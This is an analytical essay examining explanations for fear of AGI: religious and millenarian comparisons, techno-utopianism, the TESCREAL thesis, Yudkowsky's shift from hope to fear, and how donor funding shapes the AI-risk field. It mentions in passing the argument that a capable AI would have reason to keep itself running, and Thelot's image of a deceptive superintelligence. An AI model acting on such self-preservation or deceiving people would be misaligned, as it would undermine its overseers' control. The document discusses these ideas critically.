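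A group that is only trying to rescue a failed prophecy has no reason to change its date before that date arrives, and it normally moves the date later. The AI Futures Project moved its date both earlier and later, and gave reasons that others could check. Its forecasters also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, so the forecast can lose credibility gradually. If a forecaster said 65%, a sceptic said 5%, and no such AI has appeared by the deadline, an onlooker should shift towards the sceptic by a factor of about 2.7, because the sceptic gave that outcome 95% and the forecaster gave it 35%. If such AI has appeared, the onlooker should shift towards the forecaster by a factor of 13.

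Some suspicion is still reasonable, because through all these changes the predicted date was never more than a decade away, near enough to make the group's work feel urgent. The exception for a deliberate slowdown also resembles the escape clause in Elizabeth Clare Prophet's teaching, which let her followers say that their prayers had prevented a nuclear war. But outsiders could see whether a slowdown had taken place, whereas nobody could check whether an ascended master had intervened. Even a perfect forecast of when AI overtakes human researchers would not tell us whether a catastrophe follows.

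### A comparison for every side

People on nearly every side of the argument over AI have called their opponents religious. Thelot says this of those who fear AGI, and some critics say it of a family of ideas, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they call TESCREAL. Dylan Baker, an engineer at a research institute that studies the harms of AI, told the Associated Press that frightening and complex problems drive people to cults, and that tech leaders are no different except that they have billions of dollars. Tegmark, who fears AGI, accuses the companies of a "pseudoreligious pursuit" of an alternative God, and thinks the scientific case for merging with machines is no stronger than the case for an afterlife. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was also developing AI, said that people in the industry who talked about building "one true AI" almost seemed to think they were creating God.

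CenSAMM notes that liberal politicians and writers have long used the language of millenarianism to discredit rivals on both left and right as fanatics. The tactic is effective because it lets a speaker dismiss an opponent's conclusion without answering the argument for it.

Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, uses the religious language in earnest. In autumn 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, gains power over the world before Christ returns. According to press reports of leaked recordings, he said that the twenty-first-century Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop science, and he named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. He feared that people frightened of catastrophe, including one caused by AI, would accept a world government that promised to keep them safe.

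A worldwide ban on AGI would need a body with the power to enforce it, and people can worry about how that body would use its power without believing in the Antichrist. The biblical part of Thiel's argument adds little to this concern. Thiel gives the role of Antichrist to the people who want to prevent superintelligence from being built, while Thelot, also working from the Book of Revelation, gives it to the superintelligence itself, which is deceptive and persuasive and pretends to be kind.

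## Hopes for a technological utopia

Thiel's lectures also had a secular premise, that science will make the world far better if nobody stops it. Techno-utopianism is the belief that technology will bring about an ideal society. Techno-utopians expect people to build this society through research, investment and engineering, while millenarians expect a rupture that sweeps the old world away. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is a fairly pure example of techno-utopianism. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) interprets it as a vision in which growth leads to abundance through persistent, incremental progress, with no final rupture. Kurzweil combines both beliefs, since he expects engineers to build the machines and the singularity to then bring about the ideal society.

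People can build a machine badly, so an engineer who hopes for a perfect one has to consider what a faulty one would do, whereas a Christian who awaits the second coming doesn't worry that someone will botch it. A techno-utopian could therefore come to fear AGI without changing their mind about how powerful it will be.

### What hope and fear have in common

Anyone who expects either paradise or extinction from AGI has to believe that machines can match human minds, that they may do so fairly soon, and that they will then be powerful enough to remake the world. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, illustrates this with Andreessen and Yudkowsky. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and that people who delay it will be to blame for the deaths it could have prevented. Yudkowsky thinks AGI built with today's knowledge would kill everyone. But both assume that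 human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will strongly influence what it looks like.

Brennan adds a fourth shared assumption, that minds descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars, but people can fear AGI without accepting it. Kurzweil's paradise also depends on many more conditions than extinction does. Machines would have to be well disposed towards people, cure ageing and probably copy human minds into computers. Extinction requires only a system that can do enough damage and has no sufficient reason not to, so someone who thinks mind uploading is nonsense can still worry about extinction.

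Some writers define existential risk to include failing to reach a technological utopia. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism and now attacks it, distinguishes two meanings of the term in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* It ordinarily means a risk that everyone dies, but Bostrom uses it to mean a risk that humanity never fulfils its potential, which he has linked to reaching the greatest feasible control over nature. By his definition, it could be an existential catastrophe if people lived comfortably on Earth for a million years and never went any further. Torres thinks everyone should care about existential risk in the ordinary sense, but nobody should care about it in Bostrom's. So even a severe critic of the utopia accepts that people can fear extinction without wanting to fill the galaxy with digital people.

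### How the Singularity Institute changed its purpose

Yudkowsky's institute is the best example of concern about AGI risk growing out of utopian hopes. He founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The usual account, as in the encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, dates its turn from hope to fear to 2005. Hope came first, as the utopian explanation predicts, but the change took longer than the single date suggests.

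In the late 1990s Yudkowsky didn't much mind what kind of superintelligence people built, so long as they built it quickly. He reasoned that if some things really are right and others wrong, a superintelligence would find out which and act accordingly. If nothing is right or wrong, a world in which it killed everyone would be no worse than the present one, so he saw no reason to wait in either case. By 2001 he was also planning for "Friendly AI", AI designed to be good to people, but only in case his earlier reasoning was mistaken.

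Yudkowsky later saw the flaw in the idea that knowing right from wrong makes a machine good. A machine that works out the best possible action and takes it could be altered to work out both the best and worst actions and take the worst. The altered machine would know just as much about right and wrong, so knowledge can't be what makes a machine good. In his 2008 blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 AI proposals and realising what they would have led to.

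| Period | What Yudkowsky expected from a superintelligence | What he wanted to do |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | It would discover what is right and do it | Build one as fast as possible |
| 2001 | Probably the same, but it might not | Build one, with Friendly AI as a precaution |
| After 2002 | It would be dangerous unless someone designed it to be good | Work out how to build a friendly one, then build it |
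| Recent years | It would kill everyone if people built it with present methods | Stop everyone from building one until they know how |

Throughout the period covered by the table, he hoped that a good superintelligence would be immensely valuable, but he changed his view of how hard it would be to get one. Nothing happened in AI in 2001 or 2002 that would have frightened anyone, and few outsiders would have admired him for the change, so argument is the most likely cause. If so, the early history fits poorly with the simple view that people worry in response to advances in AI, unless one counts a new argument as evidence.

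The main evidence for Yudkowsky's conversion, however, is his own account, which he published on a blog that taught readers to admire people who admit mistakes. Still, the account isn't especially flattering. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says that his earlier self gave ground only gradually and kept finding new justifications for the plan he already had. One would expect this of someone who wanted the utopia before he had reasons for it.

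The institute's later conduct also suggests that it kept this hope. In November of 2005, the year of the supposed turn, a short encyclopedia-style blog entry, *Yudkowsky* (2005), still gave the institute's goal as developing a theory of Friendly AI and then turning it into software. The entry mentioned disease, poverty and hunger among the problems such an AI might help with. From 2006 to 2012 the institute held annual Singularity Summits for scientists and the public. It then sold the summit and took its present name, MIRI.

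Each explanation accounts for part of this history. Hope explains why a few people were thinking hard about superintelligence in 2000, when hardly anyone in computer science was. It doesn't explain why they became afraid, because others with the same hopes did not. For example, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term "AGI", came from the same transhumanist circles and worked for the institute. He still wants to build AGI and opposes regulating it.

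### The TESCREAL thesis

The most ambitious version of the utopian explanation comes from Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR. In a 2024 paper they attributed companies' efforts to build AGI to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Globaia, an online digest of the paper, Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, libertarian in politics and devoted to growth without limit; singularitarians expect self-improving AI to cause a break in history; and modern cosmists want humanity's descendants to spread through space and remake the universe.

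According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, the pair used writings by leading figures, journalists' reports on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources are suitable for showing where ideas came from and who knew whom, but less suitable for showing how many people in AI hold the ideas or whether those people would have acted differently without them.

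The claim that the seven movements grew out of one another is the best supported. In a later defence, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres points out that Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both took part in the Extropian movement and later founded the Singularity Summit with Thiel. Goertzel got the term "AGI" from a former employee, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Bostrom's institute in Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The critical essay *Against TESCREALISM* objects that anyone can discredit an idea by grouping it arbitrarily with bad ones. That is true, but this grouping is not arbitrary, since the same few dozen people appear across the movements. However, effective altruism began largely with efforts to fight global poverty, which owed little to the Extropians.

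Gebru and Torres also trace the movements to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose genetic or technological improvements. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page about the paper, they say racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Their examples include a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s, for which he later apologised. They also cite a former effective altruist who said the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a scoring scheme that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

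These examples show that some prominent people held such attitudes, but not how common the attitudes were. Huxley's link to eugenics is real, but most people abhor eugenics because states sterilised and killed people, and modern transhumanists say they want free choice. Choice might not stay free in a society that expected everyone to be enhanced, but that has little to do with whether an AI might kill people. Transhumanism's descent from eugenics is relevant to AGI risk mainly through the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that gives power to whoever has more of it. People who fear an intelligence explosion do tend to reason this way, but a critic can attack that idea directly, as Cegłowski did, without mentioning Huxley.

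Another claim is that the prospects of utopia and extinction together justify the race to build AGI. Torres writes in *TESCREAL*, a reference-work entry, that people in the movement think utopia is probably impossible without AGI, so humanity must build it as quickly as possible while making sure that its builders can control it. If AGI will lead to either utopia or extinction, a company can present itself as saving the world by building it first and more carefully than anyone else. Gebru and Torres add that such companies can call themselves safety organisations while releasing products that harm people now.

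Some founders of AI companies have reasoned like this, but the hope of utopia isn't enough to justify racing to build AGI. They must also assume that somebody else will build it soon anyway, and that their own company will be safer. Without those assumptions, a believer in a vast future should be patient. Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which Torres lists among the movement's founding documents, that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. People in a hurry are more likely to be hoping to escape death themselves, since someone born in 1980 would not otherwise live to see a utopia that arrives in 2150. Transhumanism and longtermism therefore support opposite conclusions about whether to hurry, which is what the acronym is supposed to explain. Torres also accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, and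 it is hard to say how much racing there would be without that motive.

### Brennan's reply and the question of who counts

Brennan agrees that the acronym can help confused outsiders. A medieval peasant who listened to Republicans and Democrats would notice how much they agree on, such as choosing leaders by vote and letting people criticise them. We could call this shared background "liberal democracy". Silicon Valley has a shared background too, which the people inside it often don't see.

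Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with a creed that everyone in it accepts. An effective altruist may be persuaded that advanced AI is dangerous without wanting to become posthuman. Some people work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Others accept the worry about AI but deny that a larger population of worse-off people can be better than a smaller, happier one. Members call this "getting off the crazy train", and they do it at many different points. Brennan also notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

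Torres replies that Gebru and Torres never said all the movements were the same, and that the objection shows "the narcissism of small differences". Whether that is a fair answer depends on who counts as a TESCREAList, which Torres has defined in different ways. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig in 2023, first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies. In Torres's later defence, a TESCREAList must want to create a posthuman species.

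A programmer might read LessWrong, give to malaria charities through effective altruism, fear that AI will kill her children and have no wish to live in a computer. She is linked to two of the ideologies, so she counts as a TESCREAList only under the loosest of the three definitions. The newest definition answers much of Brennan's complaint, but it makes it true by definition that all TESCREALists want posthumans. The interesting question then becomes how many people in AI qualify. Torres says nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and one reader answered that it was probably 5–10% of adults there and under 20% of employees at technology companies, but neither cited a survey.

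The small differences can also have large practical effects. Torres describes Yudkowsky and the accelerationist Gil Verdon as holding nearly identical views. Both look forward to minds spreading through the galaxy, and Yudkowsky has said that in an extreme case he would trade humanity for superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. But Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI companies now, while Verdon wants the companies to build superintelligence as soon as possible. To someone who expects to be alive in ten years, that disagreement may matter more than either man's hopes for the galaxy.

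Brennan thinks the disagreement is mostly about facts. On this view, whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect it to threaten human survival within a few decades, whatever their philosophy. Torres's own change of mind supports this. Torres had found the arguments that AGI could cause human extinction somewhat convincing, but dropped them because nobody had given a plausible account of how an AGI could kill everyone. Brennan probably goes too far, though, because philosophy can affect which facts seem plausible. Someone who has spent years talking with transhumanists will find it easier to believe in a superintelligence in the 2030s than someone who hasn't.

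### Deep hype and imagined futures

Other scholars focus more on how utopian promises affect money and policy than on who believes them. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) contrasts ordinary technology hype, which gathers around a product, lasts a few years and often ends in disappointment, with "deep hype", which is long-lasting overpromising about a transformation of civilisation. Because the promised change lies in an undefined future, hardly anyone can check it now, so investors and governments stay interested for longer.

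On this account, uncertainty helps sustain the promise of AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves distinguishes nine kinds. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. On money, for example, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed, according to press reports, to treat AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits, a criterion that doesn't measure what the machine can do. Hope and fear both sustain the promise, because ministers find it hard to ignore a technology that might end poverty or end humanity.

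Belsunces Gonçalves calls the paper theoretical, and its evidence is a selection of statements and documents from leading figures in AGI. This evidence can show that these people made vague and changing promises, but not that investors believed them or would have invested less if the promises had been precise. The paper also gets an important sequence wrong. It places the 2023 pause letter six days after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the US Senate in May, but the letter came out in March.

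Some of the promises can also be checked. In January 2025 Altman predicted that AI agents would soon join the workforce, and by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at some AI companies. In 2011 Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, a date that is now close. Another difficulty is that the theory can fit almost any forecast. It can explain a company head's claim that AGI is near as a way to create urgency, and a claim that it is far off as a way to avoid being held to account. Testing the theory would require saying in advance what an honest but uncertain forecaster would do differently.

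Oldenburg and Papyshev study how imagined futures shape policy. They use Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared visions of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to make possible and that institutions help sustain. They compare one manifesto-like text from each of three camps.

| Text | The future it describes | What its writers want |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* | A misaligned superintelligence wipes out humanity | An international halt or strict limits, with an "off switch" |
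| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Abundance, and perhaps life among the stars | Freedom from regulation |
| DAIR's research philosophy | Technology that serves marginalised communities | The power to refuse harmful systems, even feasible ones |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that stories like these treat the path of technology as fixed and narrow the choices that policymakers consider. This criticism fits Andreessen better than MIRI, whose demand for a halt makes sense only if people can still choose. Three texts are also a small sample, and manifestos exaggerate the distance between camps because people write them to rally supporters.

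They also describe larger studies of policy. Bareis and Katzenbach examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive but planned for it differently. Bareis and Katzenbach suggest that promises then lock governments in, because investments require returns. Bakiner read 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act and found that different groups disagreed about what AI is and how far law should guide it. These studies are good evidence that officials and lobbyists argue in terms of imagined futures, but weaker evidence that those futures cause the policies, since a government that had already decided to subsidise its chip industry would also have reason to call AI inevitable.

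### People who never wanted the utopia

If the utopian explanation is right, people who worry about AGI should first have expected wonders from it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio do not fit this pattern well. They came to AI through the centre of mainstream research rather than through the Extropians or LessWrong, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Torres calls it "unfortunate" that they joined the doomers, but does not claim that either wants to replace humanity with posthumans, and does not explain why they changed their minds. Both have said AI was advancing much faster than they had expected.

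If fear of AI grew with hope for it, Yann LeCun should be the most worried of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, because he is the most optimistic about what AI will do for people. Yet he has dismissed the fear of extinction, even though he worked on the same technology as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and saw the same results.

People can spend forty years on neural networks because they hope to understand the brain or make computers recognise speech, without expecting an ideal society. A defender of the utopian explanation could count any such grand hope as utopian, but then the explanation would apply equally to LeCun and to thousands of engineers who aren't worried.

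The utopians did influence the arguments Hinton and Bengio make. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the people around them developed much of the case that Hinton and Bengio now present, including the point that a capable system would have reason to keep itself running. Hinton and Bengio adopted that reasoning without the hope of a utopia, which is good evidence that the reasoning doesn't depend on that hope.

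Campaigners who want nobody ever to build AGI provide a different kind of test of this explanation, because they reject the technology that was supposed to bring the utopia. Members of Stop AI, a small protest group, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices to demand a permanent ban. Torres also supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one, and has called for people to slow or completely halt technological innovation. But Torres is a former longtermist who now doubts that AGI would kill everyone, and supports a moratorium more because of the harm that AI companies do today. Other campaigners may also have once hoped for a technological utopia, and a simple way to find out would be to ask them what they expected from AI before they began to worry.

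Yudkowsky wants superintelligence to be built once someone knows how to make it safe, while some other opponents want it never to be built. Both can support the same treaty for now. They would disagree about the treaty only if researchers solved the safety problem, which Yudkowsky has spent most of his life on.

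## Foundations and donors

Yudkowsky could spend most of his life on the safety problem because donors paid his institute to work on it. At first the institute had only a few donors, of whom Peter Thiel was the most important. Since 2016, a foundation funded by a Facebook fortune has given the field hundreds of millions of dollars. Some critics conclude that AGI risk gets so much attention because rich people pay for it. This explanation is about what donors choose to support, so it could be right even if every researcher the donors fund is sincere.

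### How money can change a discussion without changing minds

A donor can start by choosing whom to fund. Suppose 1,000 researchers have an opinion on whether AI could cause extinction, 100 of them are worried, and each writes one article about it in ten years. A tenth of the articles then come from worried researchers. Now a donor pays 50 of the worried ones to work on the subject full time, and each of them writes ten articles instead of one:

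worried share = (50 × 10 + 50) ÷ (50 × 10 + 50 + 900) = 550 ÷ 1,450, or about 38%

Someone who read all the articles would think worry had nearly quadrupled, although all 1,000 researchers believe exactly what they believed before.

Grants also keep people in a field. A young researcher whose funding runs out takes a job in another field and stops publishing on the subject. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge's donor profile of a group that trains policy advisers, reports that everyone who had completed the group's fellowship stayed in policy or public service.

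Donors also shape agendas by deciding which questions to fund. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, planned to spend about $10 million a year on preventing nuclear war. According to the forum post *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a team of grantmakers was ready to begin when the exchange collapsed. Open Philanthropy, the Facebook-funded foundation, then chose to concentrate on AI and biosecurity. At the time, China was expanding its arsenal and Russia, according to credible reports, had considered using nuclear weapons in Ukraine. AI became a larger part of the work on existential risk, and this did not require any change in nuclear experts' views.

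Finally, a donor can discourage criticism, often without meaning to. If one foundation pays for most of the jobs in a small field, a researcher may keep quiet about flaws in the foundation's favourite ideas for fear of losing her next grant. She still sees the flaws, but outsiders will think the field agrees with the foundation.

Donors' money has a selection effect when they choose people who already hold a view, keep them employed and fund their questions. Esteem among peers can also have a selection effect. The researcher's silence is an inducement effect, and so would be a change of mind caused by a grant.

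Selection may be unusually strong in this field because donors have little other evidence for judging grants. Campos and Schiff point out that an environmental donor can measure carbon emissions or water quality, but nobody can measure whether a grant prevented extinction. Grantmakers have to use indirect signs of success, and which signs they trust depends on their own theory of the danger. In the early years there were also no degrees or established careers in AI safety, so donors often backed people without the usual credentials.

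### The sums

| Date | Gift or grant |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2015 | Musk, Thiel, Altman and others promise $1 billion to OpenAI, then a non-profit |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million over three years |
| 2022 | The FTX Future Fund begins making grants, then loses its money in November |
| By 2023 | Open Philanthropy's grants for the field reach a total of $330 million |
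| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy, which changes its name to Coefficient Giving that month, grants $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a safety group |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving expects to give $2 billion to all its causes |

About half of the 2026 figure is a gift to charities that work on global health. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a forum post, notes that the foundation had previously committed only $175 million to these charities for the year, and that the increase may be a one-off. Even so, AI safety is far from the foundation's only concern.

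In the same years, companies spent much more on building AI. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in January 2023, which press reports put at $10 billion, was about thirty times what Open Philanthropy had given the whole field since 2016. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that by that October OpenAI was taking in $1.3 billion a year, or roughly $330 million every three months. The field is also small compared with other areas of philanthropy. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) estimates that donors gave $9–15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, about twenty times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That ratio implies that AI safety received $450–750 million.

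These comparisons show that worried donors can't outspend the industry, but they don't show that the donors had little influence on the discussion. Companies spent most of their money on chips and engineers, and few people were paid to argue that extinction was unlikely. A few hundred million dollars can have a large influence on a discussion when hardly anyone is funding the other side.

### Telling selection from inducement

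Selection and inducement would both leave people with grants more worried than people without them. To separate the two, someone would have to record applicants' views before the foundation made its decisions. Selection would mean that the winners were more worried from the start and their views then stayed the same, while inducement would mean that winners and losers started out alike and the winners grew more worried. The best comparison would be between people who only just won a grant and people who only just missed one, since they would differ in little except the money. Anonymous answers could then show whether the winners had changed their beliefs or only their public statements. A foundation that scores its applications could run such a study cheaply, but neither the main funders nor their critics seem to have cited one.

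FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 provides another test, because fraud caused it and the loss of FTX's grants had nothing to do with AI. Effective altruism relied on two volatile sources for about 85% of its money, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a forum post from that month. If worry about AGI depended closely on grants, it should have faded in 2023. It grew instead, but ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and gave people new reasons to worry. Comparing individual grantees who lost FTX money with colleagues whose funding continued could still be informative.

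Donor money can't be the original source of concern about AGI, because Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all described the danger years before Open Philanthropy had a programme on it. Some of the people who distribute the money also had to be persuaded. Alexander Berger, who now runs Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving, joined more than a decade ago to work on global health and was sceptical of its interest in AI. He now thinks its early bets on AI look good in hindsight. The evidence may have convinced him, but he also leads an organisation whose reputation depends partly on those bets.

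### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy for money for safety research. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the foundation offered $10 million a year for three years and received no shares. Karnofsky, its director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. The foundation expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It also hoped that close involvement with a leading company would raise the "general profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk and create better careers for safety researchers. Because the foundation published these reasons, they are unusually direct evidence that a donor set out to change how people saw the subject.

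The foundation also disclosed some personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation had relied largely on its technical advisers' views in judging OpenAI to be one of the two most suitable companies. Its judgement about OpenAI's importance turned out to be correct. But people tend to fund those they know and trust, so in a circle that small, a selection effect can arise without anyone planning it.

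People who fear AGI still argue about this grant. Campos and Schiff report that critics blame it for helping OpenAI speed up AI progress. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere a little later, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy a say in how the company handled safety. The grant counts against the view that donors pay only for warnings, since Open Philanthropy's largest early grant in the field went to a company trying to build AGI.

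### Weiss-Blatt's tally

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the best-known estimate of spending on AI existential risk. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she calculated that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on what she calls the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem. She used the organisations' own websites and two public databases of grants, and left out work on nearer problems such as jobs, fairness and privacy. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which she noted also supplied over 90% of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, the organiser of the 2023 extinction statement.

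That last figure explains a good deal about how the statement came about and reached the front pages, but much less about why Hinton signed it, since he did not need the Center's money.

Weiss-Blatt later raised her total to between $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, in a post that the bookmark page *Test Information Space* reproduces. The new total includes $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, which was a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. Receiving the gift doesn't show that the institute spent it on persuading people, so the larger total mixes money spent with money available to spend. The gift also means that her earlier claim that Musk provided nearly 90% of the institute's funds can't be true of its whole income.

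David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, used the billion-dollar figure to make far stronger claims. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed American distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from a "Doomer Industrial Complex". His evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. China and the United States differ in many ways besides effective altruists' spending, so a better test would compare Americans with people in similar rich countries where these donors have spent very little.

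Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits, and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered Roytburg more specifically. He argued that the donors' money does not explain public opinion, because most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. Adelstein also called the ecosystem fragmented, since Weiss-Blatt's own map shows hundreds of separate groups. This is less convincing, because hundreds of groups can depend on a few donors. Coefficient Giving says that it and its main partner provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money.

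### Funded advisers in Washington

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's summary of the findings, the three senators closest to Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had such a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay for staff in this way. Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now.

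Much of this influence was public, though Lazzaro calls it covert. Open Philanthropy had announced on its website the first 15 fellows in its own programme, who worked on biosecurity as well as AI. The Horizon Institute, which ran a similar programme with $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy, gave interviews about it. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes Horizon's aim as supplying public servants who understand technology, because lawmakers had been slow to understand social media and the gig economy.

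The worry about a conflict of interest is more serious than the charge of secrecy. A senator's office has few people who know anything about AI, so a free expert can influence which problems the senator hears about without arguing for any particular bill. This is the kind of access one would look for under the public arenas model. However, Lazzaro's account doesn't identify a vote or a clause in a bill that changed because of a fellow. Donors have also paid for similar access in the press. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes a programme, with Open Philanthropy among its backers, that pays the salaries of reporters at Bloomberg, *TIME*, the *Guardian* and other news organisations.

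Critics also disagree about whether the money helps or hurts AI companies. Politico's sources thought it helped them by distracting Congress, while Sacks thinks it turns the public against them. Some people who fear AGI object instead to what donors won't fund. *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, written by a small donor, claims that Open Philanthropy avoided policy groups that work against AI companies. A comment under *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA* cites the campaigner Holly Elmore, who says many funders won't pay for public campaigns for a pause because they want to keep their influence inside the companies. If she is right, donors have done less to create fear of AGI than to determine which response to it gets attention.

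### What criticism costs

The most detailed complaint about pressure from funders came from Cremer and Kemp, who study existential risk themselves. Their 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, criticised the field's dominant "techno-utopian approach" and argued for more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, which went through 28 versions. In a post about the experience, Cremer writes that senior scholars told the pair in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism would cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She says some tried to stop them from publishing, while others thanked them privately and said they would not have dared to write it.

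Several funders replied under the post. MacAskill said it pained him to hear this and offered to find money for serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another grantmaker wrote that such a paper would not count as a "black mark" in his decisions. A third said whoever had warned the pair "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".

Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fear of being punished by funders was warranted. Their account is good evidence that some senior people were afraid, and fear is enough to silence someone even if no funder has ever punished a critic. A public promise not to retaliate helps only if researchers believe it. It would be more reassuring to see how critics' later applications fared compared with those of equally qualified colleagues who had stayed quiet.

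Such a comparison would be difficult, as the discussion under the post shows. One reader thought the paper was badly argued and said funders are right to stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments. This sounds reasonable, but a funder who rejects a critic will nearly always think the criticism was bad, and an outsider can't easily tell a fair rejection from revenge. Open Philanthropy had recognised part of the problem in 2017, when it warned in a footnote to the OpenAI grant that a group which gets most of its money from one donor may become "accountable primarily to us", and that the donor's feedback may then distort the group's work.

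*How democratic is Effective Altruism really* quotes Cremer as later saying that she had been "entirely unsuccessful" in getting effective altruists to adopt any of her proposals, although they had held an essay competition for criticism and left 253 comments on the paper. Her complaint is about being ignored, which is different from being punished. Because she and Kemp both take existential risk seriously, their experience is better evidence of which worried people get heard than of whether money created the worry.

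### Measured funding bias in medicine

Researchers have measured the effect of funding much more carefully in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues (2017), combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors, and reported the findings as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means a result was 27% more common in the industry studies, so if 60 of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 76 of 100 industry studies would.

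| What they compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results in favour of the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions in favour of the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference, because its confidence interval includes 1. The other three suggest that industry studies found more favorable results and also presented their results more favorably. But Lundh and colleagues found no difference on most standard checks for bias, and the industry studies more often did well on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment.

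Even this evidence doesn't fully separate selection from inducement. A company may mostly pay for trials of drugs it already expects to work, or it may compare its drug with a weak rival and leave bad results unpublished. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias the standard checks can't explain.

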